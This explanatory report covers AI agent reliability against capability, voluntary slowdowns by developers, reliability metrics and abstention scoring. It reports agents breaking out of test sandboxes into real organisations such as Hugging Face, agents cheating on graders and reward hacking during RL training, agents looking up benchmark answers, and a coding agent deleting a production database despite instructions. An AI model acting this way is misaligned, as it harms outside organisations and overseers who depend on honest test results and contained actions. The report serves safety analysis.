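# Trading Capability for Reliability in AI Agents, and Whether Voluntary Slowdown Is a Credible Safety Measure

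## Agents, training stages and the ways a developer can slow down

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for example by running code or sending messages. Agents can now finish technical work that would take a skilled person hours, though often not reliably, and in 2026 some broke into computer systems they were not authorised to access. A company that builds agents can respond by giving up some of a product's capability to make it more reliable, or by delaying the development of more capable systems. Such a delay is a voluntary slowdown if no law requires it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both announced voluntary slowdowns in 2026 and gave safety as the reason.

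### From model to agent

The model inside an agent produces only text or similar output. Software around the model, called a harness, gives it instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results so that it can produce the next step. A model is working as an agent if the software lets it send an email, read the reply and carry on for an afternoon, but not if it only drafts the email for someone else to send. During training and testing, developers usually confine these actions to a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as an isolated virtual computer that limits what code a model can run and whether its actions affect the outside world.

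An agent's behaviour therefore depends on its harness, instructions and permissions as well as on the model. An agent that succeeds at a task may have had human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

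### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Its first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Frontier training is done on an industrial scale. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was built with more than 100,000 specialised chips in OpenAI's largest training run to date.

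In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of an agent's skill comes from this stage, but so does reward hacking, a well-known fault in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task. This can happen because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. OpenAI illustrates the problem with an old boat-racing program that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. When OpenAI reviewed one of its 2026 training runs, it found that complex cheating had become more frequent as the run went on, and that training had reinforced it.

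A finished model usually goes to work inside the company before the public gets it. Staff test it and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. In mid-2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produced most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The far end of this development is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher an explicit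 goal, in *Research acceleration* (2026). In November 2026, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

Release is the last stage. The developer offers the model to everyone or to selected customers, and keeps selling it while training its successor. Because the stages overlap, a company can hold one back while the others continue.

### What happened in 2026

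The question became urgent when agents from four developers left their authorised scope during tests and reached the systems of real organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the sequence of disclosures. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 30 Anthropic said, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. Meta disclosed a breach of one company on August 5, and on September 18, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The Hugging Face case is the best documented. OpenAI's account of August 26 says that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, and that no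 human had directed them to do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

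Both accounts trace the breach to agents trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI emphasised their search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI also quoted some agents that declined to join in. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. The outside investigation was narrow. Its three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week, gave the company the right to redact non-public information, and did not verify OpenAI's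 own report.

### A more dependable product or a slower frontier

A company can work on reliability problems, such as an agent that will not stop at an impossible task, without delaying the training of its next model. In the July evaluations, OpenAI's models ran without many of the protections that surround them in products. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure, for example, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the commercial ChatGPT. These restrictions were outside the model and required no new pretraining. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour on one evaluation. OpenAI gave no matching figure in that post for the legitimate work the restricted agent could no longer do, so the example gives little indication of how much capability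 was lost.

The opposite case comes from the same company in the same summer. For two weeks, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout. The pause by itself delayed a stronger model but did not change how dependable the existing ChatGPT was.

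People confuse trading capability for reliability with slowing down partly because one can lead to the other. A developer that refuses to release an agent until it behaves dependably may well release it late. Safeguards also use resources that could have gone to research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the incentives differ, because customers will pay for an agent they can trust, while any benefit from slower frontier development goes largely to people who pay the developer nothing.

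### Forms a slowdown can take

**Delaying pretraining** postpones everything that follows it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company loses ground to competitors, and Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic may lose somewhat less ground than the length of the delay implies, since its smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported. Customers would not notice the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, complained that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins.

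**Pausing RL** means leaving a pretrained model unfinished or no longer improving a finished one. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security measures that summer but did not publish a figure. The scope of such a pause needs careful reading, because a company can stop its largest runs while continuing smaller ones, as OpenAI did. Here too, outsiders depend on the company to tell them about a pause, and OpenAI's public post of August 18 described the two-week pause after it had ended.

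**Withholding a release** directly reduces sales. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from holding back new models, though Anthropic kept updating its existing lines, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The public will notice a missing model only if it was expecting one. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, the release date had never been clear, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had volunteered the information. A model withheld from the public may also still be writing code for its successor, in which case frontier development continues out of public view.

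**Restricting who gets access** is a partial version of withholding. The developer sells only to vetted customers and gives up the rest of the market for a time. This is probably the easiest form to observe, since customers know when they have been refused. A developer can also restrict access inside the company, which delays researchers who would have used the model and is as hard to observe as a training pause. Anthropic set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads stopped until it could move them to more secure systems.

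**Barring a new model from AI research** for a period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement specifically. Anthropic said in November that it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei regarded this as a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait gives human researchers two weeks to study the new model, during which the company does that research without its most capable model. The delay is modest for one model but recurs with each one that advances the frontier. Safety and security research is exempt, and the company decides for itself which research counts as safety. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether Anthropic keeps the rule.

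**Moving staff to safety work** takes skilled people away from making models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Outsiders might hear of such moves from employees, but they could not easily tell how much the moves slowed development. Some of the work also has a commercial motive. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a company with valuable model weights would want those fixed whether or not it cared about the pace of AI.

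The developer's motive is hard to establish for every item on this list. In August, Siegler (2026) set out the cynical readings in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, which were that the companies wanted to cut spending before selling shares to the public or had run out of computing capacity. He did not endorse these readings and thought developers might have been frightened by what they saw. Proof that a training run began late would not establish the reason for the delay.

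### The questions

Deciding whether reliability is worth the capability given up for it requires some way of telling when an agent is reliable. OpenAI cautioned, in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Slowing down may also not reduce risk at all if other companies carry on. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November that their September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. If a leading developer cannot see what its competitors are doing, others may not be able to tell that a slowdown has happened.

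## How reliability differs from capability and how it is measured

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, or in at least some of its attempts. An agent is reliable to the extent that it does what it should across repeated runs and changed conditions, stays within its authority, and fails in ways people can foresee. The usual test score, the share of tasks an agent completes when it tries each one once, mixes capability and reliability. An agent that fails on the same fifth of its tasks every time can have the same score as one that fails unpredictably on a fifth of its attempts. Only the first agent's owner can tell which tasks to give to a person and which to leave to the agent.

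Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from capability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They started from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance every request an agent will receive, and the websites and software it works with keep changing. Instead of a single probability, they propose twelve scores, grouped into four dimensions that recur across the older fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

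### Four dimensions

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two, under the same request and policy. To score the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from the observed success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Three successes in five give 0.04, and four in five give 0.36. This formula replaces the one in the February preprint, which gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all because of a statistical error, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. Other scores compare the types of action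 the agent took in each run, their order, and what the run cost.

Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A customer who writes "please end my plan" should get the same help as one who writes "I want to cancel my subscription". The metric is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues compute it for rephrased instructions, tools that fail or time out, and harmless format changes, such as a database returning its columns in a new order.

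Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. One part of this is calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a coding agent reports 90% confidence in its bug reports but only 55% of them are correct, a team that blocks software changes based on those reports will block many good changes. The calibration score is calculated by grouping tasks by confidence, averaging the gap between confidence and actual success across the groups, and subtracting that average from 1.

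An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which tasks it will fail. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is calculated by subtracting the average squared gap between confidence and outcome from 1. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97, and could hand the doubtful tasks to a person, though it would then complete less of the work itself.

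Safety here means only whether the agent keeps to its operating rules and how much damage it does if it fails. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. A compliance score measures how well an agent keeps to a preset list of constraints, such as checking a caller's identity, and a harm score measures how serious the consequences of violations are. Another language model judges both.

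These scores do not cover everything that went wrong in the summer of 2026. A compliance score would have registered the break-in at Hugging Face only if its constraints had covered leaving the test environment. The framework models ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

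### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two older measures show the difference between capability and consistency more simply. Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, and that its attempts are independent. Then:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k.

Evaluators compute these for each task, then average over the tasks. The order matters. For example, Agent A might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest.

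| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice if the user can easily check results and retry after a failure, for example by running a program's tests. If each attempt takes effect immediately, as with a payment, the user would prefer agent B, once someone has found out which tasks it cannot do. On the Princeton measure of outcome consistency, B scores 1 and A scores 0.36 in the long run. With only five runs per task, A's expected score rises to about 0.49 because all five runs will agree by chance on some tasks, so testing with few runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is.

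Real agents fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its pass@8 would be about 67% and its pass^8 about 33%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), they found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. That puts the agents nearer to B than an average success rate alone would suggest.

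### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used 26 of its tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. Wherever the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. They also ran five rewordings of each task, changed the formats of tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. The earlier preprint covered 14 models and, by Princeton University's count, drew on more than 500 benchmark runs.

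Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of the contrast is due to the scale. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, whereas the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on it, which left little room to improve. The more specific results are better evidence that reliability differs from capability.

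Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, which left a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k. Across runs of the same task, they chose similar types of action but in different orders, and their use of computing resources varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more.

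Another explanation is that weak agents fail consistently. On the dashboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, one with 50.3% scored 0.55, and one with 79.0% scored 0.87. The formula contributes to this pattern, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of all attempts cannot score below 0.36, while one that succeeds on 50% can score zero. The researchers wanted measures that were independent of accuracy, which the corrected formula does not fully achieve. A small model's high consistency is useful only if some of it comes from tasks the model can do.

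Calibration improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination generally rose only on τ-bench. It improved little on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.80 for calibration but 0.54 for discrimination, which is close to chance and equal to the lowest score in the table. This is probably the most important weakness the study found for anyone deciding which tasks to give an agent, because confidence that is accurate on average does not show which task is about to fail.

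On robustness, most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but oddly, rewording an instruction still made a substantial difference for many of them. On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation.

### Objections to the scores

Errors in a benchmark can look like unreliability in an agent. For example, an agent that is confident in a right answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so only the other 26 were kept. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety were better for almost every agent on these 26 tasks than on the full set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Removing the faulty tasks also leaves a small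 sample from one kind of business.

GAIA had the opposite fault, because agents could find the answers. In an audit, researchers at Princeton University found that the file holding each task also contained its solution and was in a directory the agent could open. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. An agent that looks up the same answer five times appears both capable and consistent. The researchers closed these routes for the final version, and their broad conclusion still held.

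The overall score also depends on a choice of weights, since it is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide rare disasters, but the overall score therefore leaves out how severe failures are. The dashboard's top two agents score 0.87 and 0.86, and the second would lead if a buyer ignored predictability and weighted the other two dimensions equally. The researchers accept that these choices are subjective and that practitioners may weight the dimensions differently. They tested only one harness for each benchmark, and their zero-temperature setting may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

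Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately because current agents are far from that accuracy and benchmark developers keep making harder tasks. They also concede that more consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, but the researchers consider it unacceptable if it acts alone.

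### How errors build up

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the task, it will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. To complete ten steps with 95% reliability, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation overstates failure when an agent notices and fixes its mistakes. A programming agent, for example, gets an error message when its code does not run, and can try something else. If it caught and fixed four of every five mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall from 5% to 1% per step, and it would complete ten steps about 90% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models were much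 better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. Agents still struggled without clear feedback.

Repair is also possible only when somebody can undo the mistake. In a case that Rabanser and colleagues describe, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can even understate the chance of failure, because one error can make the next more likely. When Microsoft launched a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, the chatbot became erratic in long conversations, so the company limited their length.

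### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it gives an 80% chance. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. The measure applies mainly to self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

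Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but that both had been doubling at about the same rate in data up to early 2025, every 204 days for the 80% horizon and every 207 for the 50% horizon. This looks more encouraging than the Princeton results, but the two projects measure different things. The 80% horizon averages over tasks of a given length, so an agent like B, which always fails on a fifth of them, could reach it as easily as an agent like A. It is a stricter test of capability than the 50% horizon, but does not by itself measure consistency. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that added consistency to the 50% horizon by requiring all of four runs to succeed, which made the horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

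### Whether the failure rate is constant

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Each minute of a task, measured in human working time, adds steps that could end the attempt, and Ord's model assumes that the chance of failing is the same in each minute. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

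METR's estimates for four models allow a check. A forum user, tdko, recorded the figures for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026, before it corrected a fitting mistake in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
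| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

All four models fall short of the prediction, and the two newest miss it by the most. Applying Ord's rule to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon more than four times as long as the measured one. But the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. METR had too few long tasks to put a confident upper limit on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Three of the four 80% horizons lie in that range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. The fitting method also matters. Zhao's slopes for o3 and GPT-5, from a reanalysis of METR's older data, imply 80% horizons that are 27% and 29% as long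 as the 50% horizons, fairly close to the one-third that Ord's rule predicts.

Errors in the human times are less of a problem when comparing a model's two horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affected short and long tasks alike, it would move both horizons by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

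In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second number, k, to describe how the rate changes during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means that failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5 against the measured 25. The revised model still predicts about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above the measured 27, and Ord wrote that he was puzzled by Opus 4.5's results.

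A better fit does not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed through a task. Zhao showed that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Hard tasks lower the average success rate even at short lengths, and easy tasks raise it at long lengths, so success declines more gradually than it would at any single failure rate. Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations, because large differences between tasks make runs of the same task agree with one another. In his main analyses of METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate declined within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise, as it would if errors compounded. That result rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in the newer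 data it depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths would provide better evidence than fitting another curve to different tasks.

The disagreement matters most at high levels of reliability. Under Ord's original model, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. Hamilton's revised curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain" and noted that much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

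Performance on real work is even harder to infer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. One task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued the same month that OpenAI's data on its internal research work showed the 80% horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. His evidence on that point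 comes from one company and counts against the forecasts more than against METR's measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent with an 80% horizon of an hour on METR's tasks will complete four out of five hour-long jobs in an office.

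## What extra reliability costs in capability

Developers and users can make an agent more reliable by having it abstain, which means declining to act or handing the task back, when its confidence is too low. They can narrow its permissions, require a person's approval, run a task several times and compare the results, or have the model write fixed code to do the work instead of deciding case by case. Developers can also train the model against unwanted behaviour. These measures may leave work unfinished, take up people's time, use more computing power or reduce some of the model's skill. Whether they are worthwhile depends largely on how serious a mistake would be.

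### When an agent should act

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task. A success is worth b, a failure that nobody detects costs c, and handing the task back costs h. The expected value of acting is pb − (1 − p)c, and the value of handing back is −h. Acting is better when

pb − (1 − p)c > −h, which rearranges to p > (c − h)/(b + c).

The threshold for attempting a task rises with the harm a failure would do and falls with the harm of handing the task back. If handing it back is as bad as failing, the agent should always try.

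For example, suppose two agents each receive 100 tasks. Agent X gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Agent Y gets 75 right and 1 wrong, and hands back the other 24. A success is worth 1 and a task handed back is worth 0.

| Cost of an undetected failure (c) | Value of X (90 − 10c) | Value of Y (75 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 74 |
| 1.67 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 66 |

The threshold gives the same result. If Y is X with the option of handing tasks back, X would have got 15 of the 24 returned tasks right and 9 wrong, a success rate of 62.5%. With b = 1 and h = 0, the threshold is c/(1 + c), which equals 62.5% when c is 1.67. Handing a task back usually carries some penalty, though. If the penalty for each task were half the value of a success, Y would lose 12 points and the break-even value of c would rise to 3.

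Y's advantage at high values of c depends on returning the tasks it is likely to get wrong. An agent with X's success rate that returned 24 tasks at random would get about 68 right and 8 wrong, and at c = 9 it would be worth nothing, just like X. This is why the weak discrimination in the Princeton tests matters. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces a version of the threshold to Chow's work in 1970 and warns that it is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates.

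Current models do not share a common threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied eight models on decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. It assumed that a person would complete any returned task correctly, so a success by the agent adds nothing beyond the labour it saves. This makes b zero and the threshold 1 − h/c, or 75% if an error is four times as bad as handing back. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case, and found the accuracy at which the model handed back half its decisions. This was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a fitted value above 100%, so it tended to hand back even near-certain decisions. Neither a bold nor a cautious model is wrong in general, but a company that swapped one for the other would change how often its staff had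 to step in, perhaps without knowing it.

Whoever receives a returned task can also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for a junior agent that can pass work to a more reliable senior one. When the junior has finished and is only deciding whether to submit its answer, it should ask for help if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for asking and L is the loss from an error. If the loss from an error is 20 times the penalty for asking, the threshold is 95% with a perfect senior and 85% with one that is right 90% of the time.

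### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" sets c and h to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so a model should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains.

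The researchers reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs, so the incentive to guess affects agents as well as chatbots. They think adding a few separate tests for false statements would not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that some errors arise in pretraining, even from error-free data, because many facts follow no learnable pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but accuracy-only scoring discourages this.

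*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which OpenAI published alongside the paper, includes a comparison on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher. With b = 1 and h = 0, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini is more useful once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the benefit from a right one. Abstaining more often lost it few correct answers, because o4-mini's extra answers were nearly all wrong. But more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were also wrong, and if c were 1, a user would do better not to ask either model. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention.

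As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the test instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold above with b = 1 and h = 0. A target of 50% carries a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% carries a penalty of 9, the value at which Y beat X. Stating the target lets one model adjust its caution to each penalty, whereas a hidden penalty forces it to use the same level of caution for all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the targets would be somewhat arbitrary and that real errors differ in severity.

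Kalai and colleagues show what a scoring rule rewards but do not test whether new scoring would make models guess less. Experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that instructions alone may not be enough. When they told the small model Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as handing the task back, its share of correct decisions about whether to act rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length before deciding. Training on worked calculations of this trade-off brought it to almost 100%, including on a type of decision absent from the training data. Without an accuracy figure in the prompt, however, the trained model fell to about 84%, because it had learned to apply a threshold to a given chance of success but not to estimate that chance itself.

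### Abstention during a task

Deciding whether to stop is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because the reason to stop may appear only halfway through the work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a conflicting instruction or a broken tool, so that the agent should complete one and abstain on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses can therefore get at most one task in each pair right.

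On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%, abstaining correctly more often than Gemini (79.0% against 65.4%) but completing fewer legitimate tasks (76.5% against 90.5%).

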